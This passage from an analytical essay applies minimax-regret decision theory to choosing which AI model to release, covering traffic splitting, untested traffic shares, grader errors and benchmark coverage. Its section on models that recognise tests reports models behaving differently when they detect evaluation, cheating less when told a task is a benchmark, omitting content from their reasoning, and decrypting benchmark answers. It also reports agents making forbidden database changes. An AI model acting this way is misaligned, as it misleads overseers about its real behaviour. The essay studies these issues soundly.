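Above the cut-off, infinitely many rules are optimal. Stoye's 2012 rule raises B's share of traffic along a smooth S-shaped curve as B's measured lead grows. Montiel Olea and colleagues found another rule that raises the share in a straight line and then stops at 0% or 100%. Any weighted average of the two is also optimal. For a 4-point lead in the running example, both rules send about 55% of traffic to B. For a 43-point lead, the straight-line rule sends practically all of it to B, while the smooth rule sends about 90%. Both have a maximum regret of 0.15.

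Many rules are optimal because the worst case is a tie on sampled traffic. When the models tie, a rule has to split traffic evenly on average. At other values of the true lead, it only has to keep regret at or below κ/2, which many rules do. Minimax regret therefore implies hedging after a narrow win but does not fix the exact shares.

Admissibility, another common test of decision rules, does not help in choosing among them. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that in their setting, if the data can leave the sign of the overall advantage undetermined, every rule is admissible, even one that always adopts the option with the worse estimate. They suggest choosing the optimal rule that splits least often, which in their class of problems is the straight-line rule. That rule splits only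 when the estimated interval for the overall advantage includes both positive and negative values, so it stays close to the certification threshold derived above.

A developer that judges rules by average squared regret has a reason to split traffic even with full coverage. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) found that the optimal rule under that criterion always splits. With full coverage, a lead of one standard error gives the apparent winner about 92% of the traffic, and a lead of two gives it more than 99%. As the gap k widens, the shares move towards one half.

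### Objections to splitting

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, Opocher (2026) doubts that split allocations have much practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning an intervention to a whole population at random. This objection fits most public policy, but it is less of an obstacle for a developer that serves both models from its own computers and can direct each request to either one. The developer still has to pay for running and monitoring two models, and users may notice inconsistent behaviour. If it publishes a model's weights for others to run, or has to supply a single model under a contract, it may be unable to split requests between models. Its maximum regret after an accurate test can then again be as high as κ.

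Splitting can also seem unfair, since chance alone may give two people with the same request answers of different quality. Manski replies that equal treatment can mean an equal chance of each treatment. Democracies already accept this for jury service, military draft lotteries and random drug tests. Medical ethics permits randomised trials for a closely related reason, that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Manski's reply depends on such ignorance being real, so it would not justify sending some users to a model that the developer has good grounds to think is worse for them. Assigning each request separately, instead of each user, also spreads any loss more evenly among users.

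Some decision-makers would reject splitting traffic between the two models even if it were easy and fair. Manski imagines a new disease that is fatal without the right treatment, and two candidate treatments, exactly one of which works. The first has a 70% chance of saving everyone who receives it, and the second has a 30% chance. A planner who wants the highest expected number of survivors gives everybody the first treatment and accepts a 30% risk that humanity dies out. A planner who maximizes the expected logarithm of the survival rate, which heavily penalizes extinction, gives 70% of people the first treatment and 30% the second. Like the first planner, a developer that can put credible probabilities on both models' performance and cares only about the average number of successes should give all the traffic to the model with the higher expected success rate. The case for splitting applies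 to developers that lack such probabilities or want protection against the worst outcome.

That worst outcome may also be implausible. The κ/2 floor relies on states in which one model never fails on unsampled traffic and the other never succeeds. Opocher notes that critics often raise this weakness of worst-case methods. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, argue that decision-makers may reasonably abandon a minimax-regret rule once they have seen the data. In one of their examples, a trial with full coverage gives 1,000 patients an old treatment, which works for 550, and 100 patients a new one, which works for 99. The vote-counting rule described earlier gives the old treatment 551 votes and the new one 549, so it keeps a treatment with a 55% success rate over one with 99%. The example depends on very unequal groups, which assigning patients by a fair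 coin would almost never produce, and equal groups would remove the problem. But the criticism also applies to the coverage problem. A developer that sees B win on English chat, and does not believe a complete reversal on other traffic is plausible, has little reason to hold back 45% of requests. It should state how large a reversal it does find plausible, because a tighter limit lowers the floor.

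Manski's strongest practical argument for splitting traffic is that the split need not be permanent. If the developer can observe outcomes from both models, it can learn from each period of split traffic about the requests that the original test left out, and adjust the shares accordingly. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. The κ/2 floor applies to a single decision based on sampled traffic alone, so it no longer holds once the developer starts to observe outcomes on the other traffic.

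## Applying the bound to an AI release decision

To use Manski and Tetenov's bound, a developer has to decide what counts as an option, a case and an outcome, and these decisions change κ. It also has to check four conditions behind the proof: the test cases are random draws from the frame, the models behave in the test as they do in use, the traffic stays the same after release, and the grader is right.

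### What each term stands for

| Medical trial | Release decision | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | Candidate models, or a new model and the present one | Models A and B |
| Patient | Request, conversation, user or task | Request |
| Patient's outcome | Graded score on a fixed scale | 1 for success, 0 for failure, so M = 1 |
| Patients the trial could have enrolled | Requests the test could have drawn | English chat |
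| Patients the trial could not enrol | Unsampled traffic | Other languages, files and agent tasks, so κ = 0.30 |
| Smallest difference that matters to clinicians | Largest average loss the developer accepts, ε | 0.05 |

An option is the whole system that answers the user, including the model's standing instructions, its safety filters and its tools. A developer that tests a model without the filters it will have after release has tested a different option.

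If one of the options is the present model, the developer may know more than the bound assumes. Model A already serves all the traffic, so the developer can grade a random sample of its past answers to Japanese requests and agent tasks, even if it cannot rerun those requests on model B. Suppose it finds that A succeeds on 70% of the traffic the evaluation did not sample. B's advantage there must then lie between −0.70 and +0.30, instead of between −1 and +1. The coverage term falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the floor under every decision rule's maximum regret halves, from 0.15 to 0.075. For example, suppose B leads by about 8.6 percentage points on English chat. Its overall advantage is then +0.15 if it succeeds on every unsampled request and −0.15 if it fails on all of them. The test results would be the same in both cases, so no decision rule can guarantee a maximum regret below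 half of 0.15.

The bound requires an outcome with known best and worst values. A rating from one to five stars gives M = 4, with regret measured in stars. If the outcome is a loss with no upper limit, M is undefined and there is no bound. A developer that cares about both usefulness and harm has to combine them into one score, and severe harms increase M. If leaking a password counts as ten ordinary failures, M is 10, and the coverage term κM rises from 0.30 to 3 ordinary failures per request.

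### Requests or users

The choice of unit affects κ even when the traffic stays the same. Suppose 100 users send the 1,000 requests in the running example. Fifty send only English chats, with 12 requests each. Twenty-five write only in other languages, with 6 requests each. The remaining twenty-five send 10 requests each, of which 4 are English chats, 4 include files and 2 are agent tasks.

| What counts equally | κ | Floor on maximum regret | Lead on sampled traffic needed to certify the better model |
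|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | 0.30 | 0.15 | More than 43 points |
| Each user, scored by the average over their requests | 0.40 | 0.20 | More than 67 points |
| Each user, scored by one rating for the whole month | 0.50 | 0.25 | No lead is large enough |

In the second row, the twenty-five users of other languages are outside the frame, as are 60% of the requests from the twenty-five mixed users, so κ = (25 + 15)/100. In the third row, a pilot limited to English chat can collect a valid monthly rating only from the fifty users who need nothing else. Counting by requests gives the lowest κ here because the English-only users make the most requests per person.

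The right unit depends on what the developer wants to achieve. A company that loses customers one at a time has reason to count users. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same issue in automated driving. A company whose cars drive more miles, or on busier streets, has more opportunities to crash, so its crash count means little until divided by a measure of exposure. The paper treats that denominator as part of the question, so an analyst cannot add it afterwards as a correction.

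The unit also determines what n counts. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases, and 400 prompts from 50 users are not 400 independent cases. Scoring single requests is also a problem in long conversations, because a user's second message responds to the model's first answer and would have been different with another model. Scoring whole conversations or tasks avoids this, but someone has to play the user during the test. After incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause internal deployment, it similarly concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match real deployment in length as well as in kind.

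### Random draws from real traffic

If an expert writes 400 test prompts by hand, no real request has any chance of entering the test. Strictly speaking, the sampling frame is then empty, so κ and the bound are both 1, and every decision satisfies the bound. The developer may have good reasons to believe that the prompts resemble real requests, but any guarantee then depends on those reasons, and writing another 4,000 prompts would not strengthen it. Hand-written prompts are still a good way to find faults, since a single failure shows that a fault exists.

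A milder problem arises when the test cases come from the frame in the wrong proportions. Suppose coding questions make up a quarter of English chat, but the developer draws 200 coding prompts and 200 others, so that coding makes up half of the test. Ignoring sampling error, the results might look like this:

| | Share of English chat | Share of test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
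| Other English chat | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Plain test average | | | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Reweighted average | | | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The plain average gives B a lead of 10 points, but its true lead on English chat is 4. To correct this, the developer weights each prompt by its group's share of the traffic divided by that group's share of the test. Coding prompts get a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 and the others get 1.5. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee for the 400 weighted prompts as it would for 320 unweighted ones.

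The same formula fails for unsampled traffic. Agent tasks, for example, would need a weight of 0.05/0.

The limit on reweighting has an exact form. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of requests. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all the separate kinds of request. Write P for the distribution of all traffic, Q for that of sampled traffic and R for that of unsampled traffic. Then

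P = (1 − κ)Q + κR,

and subtracting Q from both sides gives

P − Q = κ(R − Q).

No request belongs to both sampled and unsampled traffic, so the distance between R and Q is 1, the largest value possible. Therefore

TV(P, Q) = κ.

In the running example, English chat makes up 70% of all traffic and 100% of sampled traffic. The other three kinds make up 15%, 10% and 5% of all traffic and none of the sampled traffic. The absolute differences are 30, 15, 10 and 5 points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30.

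Every test set drawn from inside the frame is at least κ away from the full traffic, because it contains none of the requests outside the frame, which make up a share κ of that traffic. The test with too many coding questions is 0.325 away. Reweighting reduces this distance to 0.30, and no choice of weights can reduce it further.

A developer estimating this distance has to compare requests in enough detail. If it compares only topics, and people ask about the same topics in every language, the estimated distance will be near zero even though the test contains no Japanese.

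### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pill, which has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. When that happens, even a perfectly random sample of English chats gives the wrong success rates.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's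 Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

These figures count only what models write down, and AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The developers of the model Beam compared how often it mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations with how often it did so during deployment. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that when a model doesn't mention being in a test, that is not evidence that it is unaware of being in one.

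Recognising a test matters to a release decision only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's cheating rate was therefore 23 points lower than the older one's without the line and 46 points lower with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task, but it shows how one sentence could double the measured gap between two candidates.

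OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long agent tasks in which a model encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for shifted their success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. So what a model believes the test is about may matter more than whether it notices the test.

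Other work supports the view that no single correction is enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that altered models' awareness of tests, and reports that the effects varied in size and direction from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring such awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. Awareness can also undermine tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when given a benchmark of hard web searches, in some cases recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A score obtained that way would reveal little about how well the model searches for ordinary users.

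The bound can allow for this problem if the developer can limit its size. Let β (beta) be a cap on how far the test can distort the difference between two models on sampled traffic. If the worse model trails by Δ in real use, it trails by at least Δ − β in the test. In the worst case the developer loses β for certain, and the original derivation covers the remaining Δ − β. For two options, the bound becomes

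maximum regret ≤ (1 − κ)(0.4289 × M/√n + β) + κM.

Like the coverage term, the new term does not shrink with more testing. If both models improve by the same amount when they recognise a test, β is zero and the comparison is unaffected. If recognition could shift the difference by 23 points, as in the cheating task, the bound for the running example with 400 prompts per model would rise from 0.315 to 0.476. If the developer cannot justify any cap on that shift, the English test results provide no guarantee and the bound is again 1.

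Developers rarely publish the information an outsider would need to set β. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during behavioural audits and reported that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. More realistic tests reduce the awareness itself, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that replayed conversations bring the rate at which models think they are being tested much closer to the rate in real use.

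### Traffic that changes after release

A log contains past requests, but the release decision concerns future ones. Suppose agent tasks in the running example grow from 50 to 200 after release while everything else stays the same. The total becomes 1,150 requests, of which 450 are unsampled, and κ rises from 0.30 to 0.39. A developer that expects such growth can use the highest plausible κ in the bound.

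Changes inside the frame are harder to handle. An English question about next month's election is English chat, but today's log could not have included it. The developer has to assume that future English chat will resemble past English chat closely enough, and should state that assumption. Without it, a strict reader could count every future request as outside the frame, which would make κ equal to 1 for every test.

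The choice of model can also change the traffic. If B is much better at agent tasks, people will send it more of them. The two models then have different target populations, so the difference between their average scores reflects what users ask as well as how well the models answer. The medical version has the same problem, since a treatment's reputation can influence who seeks care, but users can change what they ask a chatbot within days.

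Dominitz and Manski base a general criticism of machine-learning practice on this kind of uncertainty. Researchers usually judge a prediction method by its accuracy on held-out data. They may split their data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. Or they may enter a competition in which a referee scores every method on the same hidden data, as in the Netflix contest to predict film choices. Dominitz and Manski object that such results come from one sample and, at best, one population. They would evaluate a method over every sample it might learn from, every population that might have produced the data, and every population to which someone might apply it.

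They illustrate this with a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient is ill. Let p be the true share of people who are ill, and suppose the method makes the same prediction for everyone. The best prediction is whichever outcome is more common, and the less common one is wrong more often by |2p − 1|. The method's regret is therefore

|2p − 1| × P(it predicts the less common outcome),

where the probability is taken over all the samples it might have learned from. If 70% of people are ill and the method predicts "healthy" after 20% of possible samples, its regret is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. This is the same calculation as for releasing the worse of two models. A test on held-out data gives the error rate of the one predictor that came out of the one sample. It does not give the 20%, and it gives the wrong p if the patients to be treated differ from the patients in the data.

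Only part of this criticism applies to a release decision. The developer has already trained models A and B, so it doesn't need to know how they would have turned out with other training data. A held-out test on a large random sample of future deployment traffic would be enough to choose between them. No such sample exists before release, so the argument about populations is the important one here. Dominitz and Manski accept that their approach often requires heavy computation. The approach also leaves the hardest judgement to the user, who has to specify which future populations are possible.

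### Graders that make mistakes

The bound treats each recorded score as the true outcome, but for many AI tasks the score comes from a language model judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop, and compared a judge's verdicts with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks whether the agent left the database in the correct final state. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark only 56.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of them and a stronger judge passed 6, while a simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11.

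Grading errors do less harm to a comparison when they affect both models equally. If a grader passes a share f of each model's failures and fails a share g of its successes, the measured lead is (1 − f − g) times the true lead. With f and g both at 10%, B's 4-point lead on English chat shrinks to 3.2 points, but B still leads. Errors that favour one model can reverse the lead. If the grader passes a quarter of A's failures because A writes more confidently, and makes no other errors, A's measured rate rises from 0.76 to 0.82 and A overtakes B. The cap β has to cover these errors too.

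Researchers often defend an evaluator by reporting how strongly its scores correlate with real outcomes. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a decision can still lose when only that correlation is known. In Viola's set-up, several models attempt several tasks, and each attempt has a real success rate and a score from the evaluator, which might be a language-model judge or a robot simulator. Viola defines a correlation's guarantee as the largest regret that any evaluator with that correlation could cause.

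Correlations guarantee very little for choosing the best model separately on each task. An evaluator can have a high correlation just by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish between the models. With K models, a correlation of r guarantees nothing unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K, so a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are 15 models. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven papers on robot evaluation guaranteed a loss of five points or less. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

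A less familiar statistic, the mean maximum rank violation, does better. For each model on each task, the violation is the largest real gap between that model and any rival the evaluator ranks on the wrong side of it. The statistic is the average of these gaps. If the average is v and there are K models, the loss from choosing task by task is at most K × v, or half that if the evaluator never ties models for first place. With five models and no ties for first place, a value of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most five points.

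Correct rankings on each kind of task are not enough to choose one model for all traffic. Suppose model A's true success rates are 90% on chats and 30% on agent tasks, and model B's are 80% and 70%. An evaluator gives A scores of 1.0 and 0.4, and B scores of 0.2 and 0.5. It ranks the models correctly on both kinds of task. But its average score is 0.70 for A and 0.35 for B, so the developer releases A, whose true average is 0.60, instead of B, whose true average is 0.75. Viola proved that no statistic that only compares models within tasks can rule out such an error by its value alone, and recommends that researchers also publish each model's true average score and its average score from the evaluator.

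These worst cases include evaluators that nobody would build, and actual losses were usually much smaller. Viola found eleven comparisons with complete published tables. Picking a single model by the evaluator's average score lost five points or less in nine of them, but it lost 8.7 points with a robot simulator and 12.5 points with a rule-based checker for web agents. The 12.5-point loss occurred even though the checker's correlation with real outcomes was 0.931.

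All these guarantees concern the tasks in the published tables. Viola also worked out when a guarantee extends to new tasks. Let b be the largest regret that the evaluator could cause on the published tasks, and suppose those tasks are independent random draws from the same source as the new ones. To be 95% sure that the average regret on new tasks is at most ε, the number of published tasks, T, should satisfy

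T ≥ 2ε × ln(20)/(ε − b)².

For a five-point guarantee, ε is 0.05. If the evaluator causes no regret on the published tasks, b is 0 and 120 tasks are enough. The requirement rises to 188 tasks if b is 0.01 and 333 if b is 0.02. The robot studies with complete tables had at most 17 tasks. The formula also covers only choosing a model for each task, so it would help a developer that sends different requests to different models but not one that has to release a single model.

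Extending a guarantee in this way again requires random sampling, and Viola notes that curated benchmarks usually don't meet that requirement. Even 333 random English tasks would support a claim only about English chat. With κ at 0.30 and a regret of 0.05 on English chat, overall regret could still be as high as 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.335.

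## How much real traffic AI test sets leave out

The running example assumes that κ is 0.30. A real developer has to estimate κ, and can do so by working out which requests in its own logs its test could never have included. Outsiders seldom have those logs, so most published studies compare the mix of tasks in a benchmark with the mix in real use, which is informative but does not measure κ.

### Estimating κ from admission rules

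The developer starts by listing every rule that can keep a request out of the sampling frame, including rules about which products keep logs and which users have agreed to research. Such rules still apply when tests use real traffic. OpenAI's replay of past conversations, for example, leaves out part of its traffic.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, published a list that other developers could copy. They built a test for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code for a user, from records of real sessions. They screened candidate tasks by five criteria:

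| Criterion | Requests it keeps out | Adds to κ? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fragments whose essential context nobody can recover | Yes |
| Difficulty | Trivial edits, simple lookups, setup without real coding | Yes |
| Inputs | Tasks that depend on private files missing from the record | Yes |
| Environment | Tasks that need logged-in services, remote systems or internal platforms | Yes |
| Distinctiveness | Repeats of a task already in the test | No, since either copy could have been the one they kept |

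Next, the developer draws a random sample of all its traffic, before any filter, and labels each request as admissible or inadmissible. The sample must be random even if the test aims for variety. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, compared ways of sampling about 100,000 monthly queries on a company's internal AI platform. They measured how far each sample's mix of applications was from the real mix, with 0 meaning identical. A random sample scored 0.001, while a method that picked prompts as unlike each other as possible scored 0.683 and so would give badly wrong estimates of traffic shares.

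Some traffic may be off limits to the people doing the labelling, such as messages from users who have opted out of research. The developer can still count those requests without reading them. If they make up a share e of all traffic, and a share r of the readable sample is inadmissible, then

κ = e + (1 − e)r.

With e at 10% and r at 22%, κ is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22, or about 0.30.

The estimate also needs an interval. Suppose the developer can read every request, labels 500 at random and finds 150 inadmissible. The estimate of κ is then 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.34. Stoye's result on uncertain κ is a reason to use the upper end. At 0.34, model B would need a lead of about 52 percentage points on sampled traffic, instead of 43, to be certifiably better. If the labeller cannot decide about another 40 of the 500 requests, κ in the sample could be between 0.30 and 0.38, before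 accounting for sampling error.

A language model can do the labelling if people check its work. Tsymboi and colleagues used one to sort requests by type of task, and it matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases. Errors of this size matter most when κ is small. If the labeller accepts a share b of the inadmissible requests and rejects a share c of the admissible ones, then

measured share = κ(1 − b) + (1 − κ)c.

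If both error rates are 5% and the true κ is 0.01, the measured share is 0.059, so a developer with a tolerance of 0.05 would wrongly conclude that the bound was of no use to it. Having people recheck every rejected request removes most of this error.

Showing that κ is small also takes a fairly large sample. If the developer checks 60 requests and finds none inadmissible, the upper 95% confidence limit on κ is still about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests, again with none inadmissible.

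### Why published studies report mismatches

According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use. Outside researchers can read the companies' own analyses, which often address different questions, or use public datasets that skew towards casual use. They can rarely check a random sample of one product's traffic against one test's admission rules, and comparing published category shares is much easier.

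A category's share of the test can differ from its share of traffic for several reasons, which affect κ differently. Wrong proportions inside the frame add nothing to κ, because reweighting can correct them. If a rule excludes a category, its whole share of traffic counts towards κ. A category can also be missing by chance. A test of 129 tasks drawn at random from the frame has a 27% chance of containing none from a category that makes up 1% of the frame.

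The combined traffic share of the categories that the rules exclude entirely is a lower limit on κ, because categories with some test cases may also contain requests that the rules exclude.

Total variation distance is harder to interpret. The previous section showed that it equals κ when all traffic is compared with sampled traffic in full detail, but published studies compute it from broad categories and whatever test cases exist. Computed that way, it is the total shortfall across the categories whose share of the test is below their share of traffic. Wrong proportions inside the frame push it above κ, and exclusions within a category push it below. Measures of text similarity have the same limitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that two sets of harmful test prompts are measurably far from ordinary queries, but this does not give κ either.

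### Coding traffic and SWE-bench

Shi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of real traffic with test sets for coding agents. They collected about 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026, taking roughly equal numbers each day from users who had consented to research. They used a language model to identify 14,603 sessions as code-related and label them by task, usage scenario, technical domain and user role. They then applied the same labels to 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a code repository and a reported problem, then tests the agent's fix.

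Debugging makes up 62.2% of SWE-bench tasks but only 14.2% of coding traffic. Programming, as opposed to other settings where people use a coding agent, makes up 98.6% of SWE-bench and 41.8% of traffic. Software developers account for 81.5% of SWE-bench and 68.0% of traffic.

The next table gives the total variation distance from coding traffic. The last column is for 300 sessions that Shi and colleagues selected to match the traffic, before they applied their admission criteria.

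| Labels compared | SWE-bench, three versions pooled | 300 Trace2Eval candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Task type, broad | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Task type, detailed | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Usage scenario | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Technical domain, broad | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Technical domain, detailed | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User role | 0.249 | 0.006 |

Almost all of the 0.572 distance for usage scenario comes from programming, where the gap is 56.8 points. The 0.724 distance for broad task type is harder to interpret because only 7,590 of the 14,603 traces have a task-type label. Of the labelled traces, 53.1% (about 4,030) are programming tasks and the other 3,560 are not. The remaining 7,013 traces have no label. All SWE-bench tasks are programming tasks. A test limited to programming would therefore leave out at least 24% of all traces if every unlabelled trace is programming, and at most 72% if none is. The published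 distance matches the upper figure. Among labelled traces alone, the test would leave out 47%.

A test can closely match the traffic on all six sets of labels and still leave out a large part of it, so the low distances in the last column do not show that Trace2Eval has a low κ. Of the 300 candidates, 129 became test tasks. If the admission criteria had removed all of the other 171, they would exclude 57% of coding requests like these. The real figure is lower because some of the 171 were duplicates or did not fit the targets for the mix of tasks. A developer that cares about everything users send to its coding agent would also count the sessions that were not about code, roughly 27% of those collected. κ would then be between about 0.27 and 0.69, assuming that the 300 candidates are typical.

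### A test that represents only programming

Strictly, SWE-bench leaves out all of this traffic. Its tasks come from problems reported on public software projects, so no private session with a coding agent could have become a task. But if a developer accepts that SWE-bench represents programming scenarios as well as a random sample would, κ is 1 − 0.418 = 0.582. With 14,603 traces, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way.

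When a programming test leaves out 58.2% of traffic, certifying a choice between two models would take a lead of 139 percentage points on the test. The largest possible lead is 100 points, so no test result can certify the choice without further assumptions. Even if model B solved every programming task and model A solved none, B's overall advantage could still be as low as 0.418 − 0.582 = −0.164. The coverage term is 0.58, and any decision rule based on the test has a maximum regret of at least 0.29.

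Only large labelling errors would change this conclusion. For κ to fall to 0.50, about 14% of the traces labelled as other scenarios would have to be programming, with no errors in the other direction. A developer can conclude more from the test if it expects programming skill to carry over to the other scenarios, but it then has to defend that expectation.

### Finer categories and different weights

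The 0.58 depends on what the developer thinks SWE-bench represents. Each row below makes a different assumption about the same 1,531 tasks.

| Traffic that the test is assumed to represent | Share of coding traffic | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All requests from software developers | 68.0% | 0.32 |
| All programming tasks, among traces with a task label | 53.1% | 0.47 |
| All programming scenarios | 41.8% | 0.58 |
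| Debugging only | 14.2% | 0.86 |

A developer could also require test requests to match two labels at once. Requests that come from software developers and concern programming scenarios make up between 9.8% (68.0 + 41.8 − 100) and 41.8% of traffic. For a test that represents only those requests, κ, the share of traffic left out, is between 0.58 and 0.90.

Splitting a category can raise this kind of estimate but never lower it. If a test's debugging tasks are all in Python, they cover the category "debugging" but not "debugging in JavaScript". If every request is its own category, κ is close to 1. Admission rules avoid this problem because they determine which requests could have entered the test, no matter how finely the requests are categorized. The choice of categories matters mainly to readers who have to work from published shares.

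Weighting sessions by importance can raise or lower κ. If the developer counts each programming session as twice as important as any other, the programming share rises from 0.418 to 0.836/1.418, or 0.59, and κ falls to 0.41. Certification is then possible in principle, with a lead of about 70 points. If the other sessions count double instead, κ rises to 0.74. κ crosses 0.5 when a programming session counts about 1.4 times as much as another session, so a fairly small disagreement about how much each kind of session matters determines whether any test result could be conclusive.

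How much a test set leaves out depends on whether users or sessions are counted. In Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026), managers made up 23% of the people in a survey linked to their use of Claude, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. A test set without management tasks would leave out 4% of sessions, while one that could not include managers would leave out 23% of these users. Part of the gap arises because managers also use Claude for other work. The survey covered only people who chose to answer and used Claude fairly often.

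Conversations could also be weighted by how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they use. Anthropic found that work conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. If a product's conversations were split evenly between these two kinds, a test without app-building would leave out 50% of conversations and about 94% of tokens. A developer might choose this weight if its main concern were wasted computing time, but a user asking for medical advice would have little reason to accept it.

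### Surveys of what benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to official lists of American occupations and work activities, and people checked 90 of the matches. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of job families and 85.4% of work activities. Larger benchmarks did not necessarily cover more. WebShop, a shopping test with 12,251 tasks, covered 8.7% of job families, while GDPval covered 47.8% with 220 tasks.

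Wang and colleagues also compared the number of tasks in each field with employment and pay. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work for 0.3%. If a developer's target population were all American work, counted by jobs, a test limited to computing and mathematics would have a κ of about 0.92. But people in those jobs use AI more than most. They made up about 30% of Anthropic's survey respondents, a proportion Anthropic describes as comparable to their share of Claude use, so κ for a product like Claude would be nearer 0.70.

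*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the same official list of 41 work activities to help a bank compare models. The benchmarks covered 24 of the activities, compared with 35 (85.4%) in Wang and colleagues' study. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks according to the cognitive work they require, while Wang and colleagues assigned individual tasks to every activity involved and included tests of physical and social tasks. The number of activities covered evidently depends heavily on how researchers do the matching.

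Neither count estimates κ, because each activity counts equally regardless of how many requests it generates. The 17 activities missing from Hudson's benchmarks include operating vehicles, which few people will ask a chatbot to do, and resolving conflicts, where requests for advice may be common. Hudson also found that many models have no published scores on the benchmarks for specialised areas such as compliance. A benchmark does not reduce κ for a choice between two models if neither has been tested on it.

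In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a survey of Danish workers and records of over four million Claude prompts to identify six common uses of AI: summarising, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and retrieving information. They found suitable benchmarks for four of these, but no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

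Miller and Tang classified the 100 most common tasks, which made up about half of all prompts, by six overlapping uses whose shares add up to 187%. Reviewing work, which had no benchmarks, was relevant to 58.9% of the classified use, but because the uses overlap, this doesn't mean that κ, the untested share of traffic, is at least 0.59. Technical assistance, which does have benchmarks, was relevant to 65.1%, so at most 34.9% of the classified use involved only untested uses. κ could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.8, depending on whether a partly tested request counts as covered and on what the other half of prompts contains. These figures are from 2025, and newer benchmarks may have filled some of the gaps.

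A benchmark can also include a request but fail to measure part of what the user needs. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) audited 16 benchmarks related to alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. Two trained coders rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, and they agreed on 92% of ratings in the main audit of 11 benchmarks. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or flagging uncertainty. Only one of the 11 in the main audit earned even partial credit for measuring whether users can control how the model reaches its answer.

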